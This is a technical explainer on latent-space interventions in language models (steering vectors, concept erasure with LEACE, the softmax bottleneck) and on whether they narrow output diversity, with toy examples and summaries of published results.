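# Latent space constraints in language models and whether they narrow output

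## What a latent space is and what it means for output to narrow

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, often thirty or more, transforms these lists, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then samples one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

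A hidden state, written h, is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. A hidden state with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a layer's latent space is the space of all its possible hidden states. Distances and directions in that space can carry meaning, so a researcher can change what the model writes by changing the numbers while it runs, without retraining it or editing the prompt. A latent constraint is any such intervention that pushes the hidden state, bounds it or removes part of it. Researchers have used these interventions to make output more truthful, more cheerful or less toxic.

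A constrained model might also produce a smaller range of text. Testing this takes care, because "range" can mean at least four things, and a single intervention can increase one while eliminating another.

### From hidden state to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer computes an update from the token's own hidden state and the states of earlier tokens, then adds that update to the token's hidden state. The running sum is called the residual stream. An edit to the stream at layer 10 stays in the sum, and every later layer computes its update from the edited version. Some of those updates may amplify the edit and others may undo it, so the geometry of the edit alone rarely determines its effect on the text.

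After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with one output vector wᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, zᵢ = h·wᵢ, and the result is that token's logit. (Most models rescale h first, which makes no difference to the points below.) The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, and one whose logit is 4 higher is about 55 times as probable.

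The familiar ways of making text more or less varied all work on this last step. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, a temperature below 1 sharpens it, and top-k and nucleus sampling remove unlikely tokens. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026) point out in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* that these methods leave the model's internal computation unchanged. A latent constraint acts earlier, so it can change which tokens are likely candidates as well as how close their probabilities are.

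### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why shifting a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, can change the tone or topic of a text instead of scrambling it. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis that high-level concepts such as honesty or toxicity correspond to approximately linear directions in latent space. A direction is a unit vector v, and the dot product h·v gives the component of the hidden state h along it, which under this hypothesis represents how strongly the concept is present.

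Finding a direction takes little data. Deshpande and colleagues collected 128 pairs of texts per concept, with one text in each pair showing the concept and the other its opposite. They recorded the hidden state at the last input token of each text. The simplest of their four methods uses the average difference between the two groups of states as the direction. The hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions is a working approximation, and experiments that turn single features up and down have produced some evidence against it.

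Given a direction, there are three basic things to do with it:

- Adding: replace h with h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ is the steering strength.
- Deleting: replace h with h − (h·v)v, for unit v, which sets the component along v to zero.
- Bounding: leave h alone while h·v stays within a set limit, and move it back to the limit when it goes past.

Adding a fixed vector λv moves every state at a layer by the same amount, so the distances between states don't change, and subtracting λv would restore the originals. Deleting the direction v removes one dimension from the space. Two states that differed only along v become the same state, and no later layer can recover the difference from that state alone. Bounding leaves states inside the limit unchanged and flattens those outside it onto the limit. These effects on states don't settle whether output narrows, because the softmax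 means that addition may narrow it and deletion may not.

A value of λ can be interpreted only in relation to the model it is used with. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used strengths of 1 to 4 on Llama 3.1 models, and the models frequently broke down at the higher values. Gemma 2 models needed strengths of 25 to 100 and remained stable at 100. They attribute the gap to architectural differences and to the Gemma models' larger hidden states.

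### A model with three tokens

A toy model shows how the operations and the softmax interact. Its hidden state has two coordinates, and its vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with output vectors (2,0), (0,2) and (0,0). If a prompt puts the hidden state at (1,0), the logits are 2, 0 and 0.

The spread of the resulting distribution has a standard measure, its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token is certain. With three possible tokens, it is highest when all three are equally likely, at ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats.

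| Operation | New state | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Add (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Add (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Cap the first coordinate at 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Delete the first coordinate | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

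The two added vectors have the same length but opposite effects on entropy. Pushing the state towards the token that already leads sharpens the distribution. Pushing it towards a rival flattens the distribution at first, but a large enough push makes the rival dominate. Adding (0,5), for example, gives B more than 99.9% of the probability and reduces the entropy almost to zero. Whether steering lowers entropy therefore depends on the vector's direction and length and on the starting state.

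In this example, deletion raises the entropy for each prompt but also removes the difference between prompts. If a second prompt puts the state at (−1,0), its logits are −2, 0 and 0, so A gets about 6% and B and C get 47% each, with an entropy of 0.89. Before the deletion, the first prompt mostly produced A and the second rarely did. After it, both states are (0,0) and both prompts give the same even split.

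Adding a large vector to the hidden states can also make the output stop depending on the prompt. Adding (0,5) to both states leaves them as far apart as before, but both prompts now produce B nearly every time. The hidden state still contains the information about the prompt, but that information no longer shows up in the output.

### Four kinds of narrowing

Next-token entropy measures uncertainty at one step after one prompt. It takes little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities, but it is easy to over-interpret. A low value is desirable after "the capital of France is". A high value may mean that the probability is split between "big" and "large", a choice that doesn't change the content of the answer.

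Sample-level diversity is variety of wording within one response, and set-level diversity is variety across a collection of responses. A model that writes the same richly worded essay every time has high sample-level diversity but no set-level diversity. According to Deshpande and colleagues, earlier evaluations of long steered texts checked whether the steering had worked and whether the text was coherent, but did not measure either kind of diversity.

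Prompt sensitivity is how much the output distribution changes when the prompt changes, and it is what vanished in the toy model. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a clean way to separate it from the rest. They studied the reasoning text that agents write before each action while reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, reshapes them. Write X for the prompt and Z for the output. A standard identity from information theory splits the total entropy of the output:

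H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X), the within-prompt entropy, is the average entropy that remains once the prompt is fixed. I(X;Z), the mutual information, is how much can be inferred from the output about which prompt produced it. If each prompt in the toy model comes up half the time, the total entropy is 1.08 nats, of which 0.30 is mutual information and 0.78 is within-prompt entropy. After the deletion, the total is 1.10 nats, all of it within-prompt entropy. A researcher who tracked only total entropy would see almost no change, and one who tracked within-prompt entropy would see an improvement.

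Wang and colleagues found this condition in trained agents and call it template collapse. The reasoning varies between attempts at the same problem but hardly depends on the problem. To test for this, they took a piece of reasoning, computed its probability under each of the 64 prompts in a batch, and checked whether the true prompt gave the highest probability. If the output ignores the prompt, the check succeeds one time in 64, or about 1.6% of the time. Across their runs, one estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. These correlations are modest, and the cause was training rather than editing of hidden states, but the identity holds whatever the cause.

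Set-level diversity is also ambiguous, because a "set" can come from one prompt or from many. Khalid and colleagues generated 50 stories from a single prompt, so differences between their stories are within-prompt spread. Deshpande and colleagues used responses to 100 prompts, and Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, used summaries of 500 news articles. In a set drawn from many prompts, diversity can fall because the model repeats the same phrases more often or because its responses depend less on what each prompt asked for, and a single score for the whole set can't distinguish the two.

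### Measures that count words

MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is a sample-level score. It tracks the ratio of distinct words to total words through a text, which starts at 1 and falls as words recur. When the ratio drops to a threshold, conventionally 0.72, that stretch of text ends and the count restarts at the next word. The score is the average length of these stretches, so a text that soon repeats itself scores low. MTLD's main advantage is that it hardly depends on text length, unlike most scores built on word counts.

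Shaib and colleagues define two measures of sets of texts that recur throughout research on this question. The first, n-gram diversity, is based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It joins all the responses into one string, divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number for each n from 1 to 4, and adds the results, so the highest possible score is 4. The second, the compression ratio, is the original size of the same string divided by its size after compression with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. Gzip saves space by exploiting repeated strings, so a high ratio means redundant text. Some papers invert this ratio, so it helps to check the definition before comparing results. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), for example, divides compressed size by original size for a pair of responses, so a high value means diverse text.

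Length distorts both scores. Shaib and colleagues measured a compression ratio of 2.62 and an n-gram diversity of 2.64 on a set of news articles averaging 452 words. When they scored only the first three sentences of each article, about 76 words, the ratio fell to 2.37 and the n-gram diversity rose to 3.04, so the excerpts looked more diverse than the articles they came from. This matters for steered text because steering can itself change the length of responses. Deshpande and colleagues cut every response in a set to the set's median length before computing the compression ratio, which they say reduces the bias without removing it.

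The other weakness of counting words is that paraphrases can score as diverse. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compare two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a walk in the park. One set describes somewhat different situations, including a walk without the dog, while the other rewords the same walk. A diversity score based on word overlap wrongly rates the paraphrases as more diverse, giving them 0.59 and the varied set 0.49.

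### Measures that compare meanings

An embedding model is a separate network that turns a whole text into one vector. It is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For a set of responses, researchers commonly average this distance over all pairs.

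Average dissimilarity becomes less sensitive to the number of kinds of response as that number grows. Suppose a set contains m equally common kinds, each entirely unlike the others. The average, with each response also paired with itself, is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Each doubling adds half as much to the score as the one before, so a model could lose half of a wide repertoire and the average would hardly change.

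Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this flaw. Take n responses and a similarity function that gives 1 for identical ones. Put all pairwise similarities into an n × n matrix K and compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. (These have nothing to do with steering strength; the Greek letter does double duty.) The eigenvalues are never negative and they sum to 1, so they have an entropy just as probabilities do, and the Vendi Score is its exponential:

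VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The formula gives the effective number of different responses in a set. It is 1 if all n responses are identical and n if no two have anything in common. Sets with two, four and eight equally common kinds of response score 2, 4 and 8. Uneven sets score lower. For example, 90 copies of one response and 10 of a completely different one score about 1.4, because most of the responses are the same. Effective rank uses the same formula on a matrix of hidden states.

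Khalid and colleagues asked five small models to write 50 children's stories each in Arabic. With ordinary sampling and no intervention, the Jais 8B model scored 4.71, meaning its 50 stories were about as varied as five stories with nothing in common. The best of the five models scored only 10.45. These scores depend on the embedding model, and two stories written for the same reading test rarely get a similarity near zero, so comparing scores under one fixed setup is safer than interpreting a score on its own.

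In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how far these measures can be trusted. They split diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items spread over them) and disparity (how unlike the categories are). They built series of five datasets, with 10,000 items in each, in which only one of these changed from step to step, and checked whether 21 measures put the five in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi Score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built over the embeddings, got 0.88. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but on real sentences its correlation dropped to roughly half, and they advise against using it.

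However, average pairwise distance did better with some other embedding models, so part of its weakness comes from the embedding model it was paired with. The result is still a reason to put less weight on findings about narrowed output that rest on average distance alone. None of the 21 measures responded to just one component, so a falling score shows that some component has shrunk, but not whether the model has dropped some kinds of answer, come to favour one of them, or moved them all closer together.

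### When broken text looks diverse

Pushing a hidden state far enough makes the model produce loops, fragments or nonsense instead of usable text. This is called degeneration, and diversity measures give contradictory results for it.

Nonsense tends to score as diverse because random words seldom repeat, which makes MTLD high and leaves gzip little to compress. When Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in sentences, the resulting sets scored as highly diverse on measures based on word overlap. Measures based on embeddings did better, as judged by a language model that agreed with human raters about 81% of the time.

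Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) ran into the same problem in *I've Seen How This Goes*. Their method feeds a set of responses to a language model one after another and records how improbable the last one is, given the earlier ones. If the responses follow a pattern, the last one becomes easy to predict. Random characters stay hard to predict, so this score alone would rate pure noise as very diverse. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a coherence term, which is small when the model assigns low probability to the individual responses.

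When the small model GPT-2 scores the text, the product works as intended: noise gets 0.04, one repeated response pattern 0.10, several patterns of scrambled text 0.19, and several coherent patterns 0.26. With a stronger model, Qwen2.5-3B, noise still scores lowest, but the scrambled patterns score 0.29 and the coherent ones 0.19. The correction catches complete noise but can miss text that is only partly broken, which is the more likely result of pushing a hidden state slightly too far.

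Loops can score as repetitive or diverse, depending on the level of measurement. If each of 50 responses repeats a single word to the end, with a different word in each response, MTLD is at the bottom of its range. Next-token entropy is close to zero once a loop has started. Gzip shrinks the set to almost nothing, so the compression ratio indicates extreme redundancy. However, an embedding model may well place the 50 texts far apart, which raises the Vendi Score. Khalid and colleagues left any condition with more than ten collapsed stories out of fifty off their chart of quality against diversity, on the ground that repetitive collapse inflates the diversity scores.

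If every response fails in the same way, all the set-level measures will show that the output is uniform. The Llama models that Cegin and colleagues steered too hard sometimes returned nothing, and a set of empty responses is completely uniform. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the Vendi Score with a separate measure of quality. This is close to a requirement for steered text, because a drop in diversity could mean either that the model has settled on one good answer or that it has stopped working.

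## The limit set by the width of the last layer

Every standard language model has a built-in limit on its latent space, even before anyone edits a hidden state. The model turns the D numbers in its final hidden state into scores for a vocabulary of V tokens, where V is much larger than D. In the open model Olmo 3 8B, D is 4,096 and V is 100,352. Specifying any possible probability distribution over that vocabulary would take 100,351 numbers (the last probability follows from the rest), so the final hidden state has about one number for every 25 needed.

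Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The unedited models used as baselines in steering experiments all have it, so it helps to know how much it already narrows their output.

### Why log-probabilities have about D dimensions

The output vectors wᵢ form the rows of a matrix W, which has V rows and D columns. The logits are z = Wh, a weighted sum of the D columns of W with the entries of h as weights. Whatever h the earlier layers compute, the logits stay in the space spanned by those columns, which has at most D dimensions.

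Softmax hardly changes this. Taking logarithms of its formula gives

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − c, where c = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The number c is the same for every token, so subtracting it can add only one new direction, the vector of all ones. The log-probabilities therefore lie in a space of at most D + 1 dimensions.

Yang and colleagues applied this to a whole language. They considered a table of the true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. If the table's rank, the number of independent rows it contains, is greater than D + 1, the model's distribution is wrong for at least one context, however good its other layers are. Nobody has the true table, so they could only conjecture that its rank is high. They argued that the likely next words shift too subtly with context for a few hundred basic patterns to cover them.

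"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" removes the limit on rank by computing several softmax distributions from different states and averaging their probabilities. On Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, this lowered a recurrent network's perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln p given to the correct token, so lower is better. The gain was modest, and it came from a network far narrower than current models.

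### A model with a single number

Suppose D is 1 and there are three tokens, L, M and R, with output weights −1, 0 and 1. The logits are −h, 0 and h, and the probability of the middle token is

p(M) = 1 / (e^−h + 1 + e^h)

Since e^−h + e^h is never less than 2, p(M) is never more than one third.

| h | p(L) | p(M) | p(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
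| 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

M can tie for the highest probability at h = 0, but no state makes it the single most probable token. Its probability never reaches zero, so a model that samples will still sometimes produce it.

With the same weights, M's logit is always halfway between those of L and R, so p(M) is always the geometric mean of p(L) and p(R). If the probability should be split evenly between L and R, the model has to give M as much as it gives each of them, so the width limit makes the distribution *more* spread out than it should be.

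A second dimension removes both restrictions, as long as M's vector is not on the line through the other two. With L at (−1,0), M at (0,1) and R at (1,0), the state (0,3) gives M 91% of the probability. The state (0,−3) gives M about 2% and splits the rest evenly between L and R. Every distribution with no zeros is now possible, because three probabilities have only two independent ratios.

### Recovering the hidden state from the probabilities

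The step from D numbers to V probabilities also loses nothing, under one mild condition. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that the output probabilities determine the final hidden state up to a linear map. The core of the proof is a subtraction. Pick any token r as a reference and compare the others with it:

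ln pᵢ − ln pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h

The constant c has cancelled, so the log-ratio is linear in h. Choosing D tokens gives D such equations. Together, they make the vector of log-ratios equal to Ah, where A is a D × D matrix built from the output vectors. If A has full rank, the log-ratios contain all the information in h, and anyone who knows W can solve for h. In the one-number model, a single ratio is enough, because ln p(R) − ln p(M) = h.

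The condition can fail when some of the chosen tokens have nearly linearly dependent output vectors. Nazir and colleagues got better results from D + 100 randomly chosen tokens than from the first D tokens.

Two prompts with different final states therefore give different probability distributions, though it may take many samples to notice the difference. Deleting a direction can merge the states for two prompts, as the toy model in the previous section showed, but the last layer of a normal model doesn't do this.

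### Tokens that can never rank first

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) generalizes the middle token's problem using the convex hull of the output vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A vector inside the hull is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits for any h. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so some other token always scores at least as high.

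Demeter and colleagues looked for such tokens in small recurrent models. In one architecture they counted 6,155 interior words at a width of 50, 5,205 at 100 and 2,064 at 200. These counts may be unreliable because the search was approximate, and because they set its threshold for each model to the lowest value that flagged at least 1,000 words, so it was bound to find some. The probabilities the models gave to flagged words are better evidence. At width 200, they took the 500 flagged words that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text, and the peak probabilities of these words averaged 0.11%. In a simple model based on three-word sequences, which has no such geometric limit, the peak probabilities of flagged words averaged 12.5%.

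Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate search with an exact one. For each doubtful token, a linear program either finds a state in which the token ranks first or proves that there is none. They tested 150 public models:

- None of the 7 language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never rank first.
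- Of the 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens. All 13 came from one family of 32 models with a width of 512.

Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports the same check on two more language models, which also had no affected tokens.

This is because, in a space with many dimensions, nearly every point in a random cloud is a corner of the cloud's convex hull. Grivas and colleagues found that with 10,000 random output vectors, no token's vector should lie inside the hull once the width passes about 30. Current models have widths in the thousands, so the theorem, though correct, has little relevance to them.

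### How far down the list the limit reaches

Researchers have since looked beyond which token ranks first to the rest of the distribution. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token the right probability to any accuracy, whatever the vocabulary size V. For example, if the output vectors sit at different points on a circle, each is a corner of their convex hull. Pointing the hidden state h at a token's vector then ranks that token first, and lengthening h raises its probability from 1/V towards 1.

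This shows only what is possible. With 100,352 unit vectors on a circle, neighbours are so close that the hidden state would have to be about 500 million units long to give one token a lead of a single logit. A wider layer allows the same lead with states of ordinary size. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) reports that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for rather large values of m.

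The width of the last layer does limit how a model can order its whole vocabulary. The one-number model can produce only two of the six possible orders of its tokens without ties. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random matrix with seven tokens and three dimensions allows 352 of 5,040 orders, or 7%. The share shrinks extremely fast as models grow, until a full ranking of the vocabulary can identify the model that produced it. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the small model Pythia 70M could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings recorded from it beforehand.

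However, these impossibilities tend to appear well down the list. Finlayson and colleagues found that the output matrix of Olmo 3 8B's instruction-tuned version could reproduce the first 2,480 places of a ranking from Olmo 3 8B, but not the 2,481st. This test covered only one ranking and two closely related models. Half of the rankings from Pythia 70M, which has a width of 512, became impossible within the top 370 places for a sister model trained on slightly different data. Even so, the top few hundred places usually cover most of the tokens a model has any real chance of sampling.

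There is an exception, and it concerns likely words. Training gives related words related output vectors, which is far from a random arrangement. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) uses the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, then w(king) + w(woman) = w(queen) + w(man), and the probabilities obey

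p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

If the output vectors for "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form an exact parallelogram, the probabilities of "king" and "woman" must have the same product as those of "queen" and "man". In a story whose only characters are a king and a woman, there may be a point where either could be mentioned next. The model can't give "king" and "woman" 45% each, because the remaining 10% is too little for "queen" and "man" to match the product. It has to favour one of the right words or give more probability to the wrong ones. Real parallelograms are only approximate, so the two products don't have to match exactly, but a width limit could plausibly affect text that someone reads in this case.

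### Does language need more width?

Yang and colleagues' conjecture that natural language has high rank went years without a direct test on large training corpora. Izzo (2026) tested it in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, using the Pythia models, whose training text is public. For roughly 84,000 contexts in that text, Izzo counted which tokens came next. He fitted these distributions with a softmax of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, letting the vectors that stood in for hidden states take any value. The fit was far closer than that of any trained Pythia model, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. So something other than width limited the models' accuracy on these contexts.

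The comparison favours the free fit because a real model must compute its states from the text and makes about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo leaves open whether the low rank would persist with many more contexts. Given the result about top tokens, I expect contexts with one dominant continuation to need little width in any case. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it goes against the conjecture.

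Width may limit what a model learns more than what it can express. During training, the error signal starts as V numbers, one per logit, and passes back through W, which reduces it to D numbers. Godey and Artzi measured this in five model families and found that 95–99% of the signal's norm is lost at that step. They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to match the rank-32 model's performance after about 11 billion.

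A lower rank also restricts which distributions a model can express, so that experiment can't separate the two effects, but a second one can. Godey and Artzi made up a language in which every text is a single token repeated, which a model with two dimensions could express almost perfectly. They trained models with a width of 576 on it and raised the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to 131,072. With the largest vocabulary, the models didn't converge properly at any learning rate the researchers tried. The failed models drifted from the repeated token to wrong ones rather than getting stuck on a few tokens, so their output was more varied than it should have been.

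### What sampling leaves possible

Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so a model that samples from the full distribution can produce any sequence of tokens. Decoding rules that truncate the distribution can prevent this. In the one-number model, always choosing the most likely token excludes M. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it excludes M at h = 2, where R alone has probability 0.867, but at h = 1 it keeps M and excludes L. The width determines which distributions the model can produce, and the truncation rule determines which tokens are then excluded.

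*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) extends the question to whole texts. A model that always picks the top token gives one output per prompt, so it can't have more outputs than distinguishable prompts. If the model computes with precision ε and its states stay within a radius r, prompts of m vectors, each of width D, can produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(Dm) outputs. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ sequences of length n, so beyond a length proportional to Dm, the model can't produce most sequences.

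One test of this bound optimised up to five input vectors to make a model reproduce a given passage. The success rate stayed high up to a certain passage length and then dropped sharply, and that length grew almost perfectly in line with m. The simplest version of the bound was about 8 to 20 times too high.

Meyer and colleagues' claim that no inference strategy can generate the sequences beyond reach is too strong for sampling. Their argument shows only that such a sequence can't have a probability above 50%, since a sequence more likely than that would have the top token at every step. Almost any long text falls below 50% anyway. A narrow last layer can prevent a model from strongly favoring a particular text, but sampling can still produce that text unless a decoding rule excludes it.

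## Deleting a concept from the hidden state

The last layer of an ordinary model keeps prompts with different final states distinguishable. Concept erasure deliberately removes some of the differences between those states. A researcher picks a concept, such as whether a word is a noun, finds the part of the hidden state that predicts it, and deletes that part. In the toy model, deleting one of two coordinates made both prompts produce the same distribution. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so deleting one, or even twenty, might change very little.

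### Finding the direction and removing it

To erase a concept, a researcher starts with hidden states labeled for that concept and uses them to find a direction, either by training a linear classifier or by taking the difference between the classes' average states. The researcher projects this direction out of every state, then trains a new classifier to predict the labels from the edited states. If the new classifier does better than a constant guess, the states still contain some information about the concept.

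An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats this cycle until the classifier fails, which can remove much of the hidden state. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) tried to erase part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT, a small model whose hidden states have 768 numbers. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still partly recover the labels. Their own method removed 17 dimensions and left no information about the labels that a linear classifier could use.

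LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, rests on the theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. Equal averages are sufficient because replacing each state with its class average can't increase a linear classifier's expected loss when the loss is convex. If the averages are all equal, the classifier then receives the same input every time and makes a constant guess, so its original loss can't have been lower than that of the best constant guess.

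Many projections make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the states least, in mean squared distance. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the states. If Σ is invertible, the general formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The edit always moves a state along δ, but the distance depends on the rest of the state. Suppose a state has two coordinates, each with variance 2 and with covariance 1 between them, and two equally common classes have averages (1,0) and (−1,0). Plain deletion turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₂), while LEACE turns it into (h₂/2, h₂), because h₂/2 is the best linear prediction of h₁ from h₂. Both edits move the class averages to (0,0), but the mean squared change is 2 for plain deletion and 1.5 for LEACE. Both also flatten the plane onto a line,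 so LEACE still loses a dimension.

Deleting a concept can leave the rest of the information largely intact. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could recover it no better than chance, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose the hidden state is a single number. Class A states are −1 or +1, equally often, and class B states are always 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE removes nothing, yet squaring the number separates them perfectly. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Transformer layers are nonlinear and can compute functions like squaring, so a model may still use a concept that LEACE has erased. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the hidden state,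 unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

Even the linear guarantee doesn't cover ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when the class averages are equal. If class A is at 1 nine times in ten and at −9 otherwise, and class B is always at 0, both classes average 0. A random member of A still scores higher than a member of B 90% of the time.

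### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer also changes the states at all later layers, so an eraser fitted to the original model may miss whatever the later layers reconstruct. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted and applied LEACE at the first layer, ran the edited states through to the next layer, and repeated the process up to the last layer. They call this concept scrubbing.

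They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured how well the models then predicted ordinary text. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the loss for five of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency, not the context.

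| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Deleting a few arbitrary dimensions at every layer barely affects these models' performance, but deleting the part-of-speech dimensions makes it much worse. The number of deleted dimensions is therefore a poor guide to the damage. After losing the part-of-speech dimensions, the two largest Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context, which means they hadn't simply fallen back on common words.

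The loss doesn't show whether the models' output narrowed, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. If that probability is 1%, the loss is the same whether the other 99% is spread evenly over 99 wrong tokens, for an entropy of 4.6 nats, or falls on a single wrong token, for an entropy of 0.06 nats.

The result also depends on the eraser. An earlier method called SAL, which satisfies the same linear guarantee but makes larger edits, pushed LLaMA 7B to 3.24. A researcher with only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech, and LEACE may still overestimate it somewhat. A model that can't tell nouns from verbs also seems unlikely to write fluent text, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

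### Removing the "language model" disclaimer

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studies a much narrower behavior, the habit of answering personal questions with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI". It covers eight chat models with up to 9 billion parameters and starts with the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. On prompts that invite a model to describe itself, 53% of responses contained a disclaimer with the template and 36% without it. Experiential language, such as "I feel", rose from 1% with the template to 15% without it.

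In three of the models, Maczan took the average hidden state during disclaimers at one middle layer and subtracted the average state the rest of the time. Maczan then "removed" the resulting direction by subtracting twice that vector at every generated token. This is steering with a negative strength, so distinct states stay distinct, and it can push a state's component along that direction well past zero.

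| Model, with template | No edit | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% |

A random vector of the same length had little effect on Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, it cut disclaimers by 25 percentage points, while subtracting the real direction cut them by only 10, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation. The 10-point drop is therefore weak evidence that this particular direction matters. The increase in disclaimers from adding the direction is stronger evidence, since the random vector reduced them.

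Subtracting three times the vector instead of two cut the disclaimer rate to 5% but left 15% of the steered texts broken. At six times, the disclaimer rate was zero whether Maczan added or subtracted the vector, but every text was broken, so counting only disclaimers would have made a failure look like a complete success.

Subtracting the disclaimer direction reduced disclaimers but left the amount of experiential language mostly unchanged. This is less surprising given that Maczan also found a direction for the experiential voice, whose cosine with the disclaimer direction was between 0.17 and 0.44. If the two voices were opposite ends of one scale, the cosine would be close to −1. Because it is positive, subtracting the disclaimer direction also moves the state slightly away from the experiential voice.

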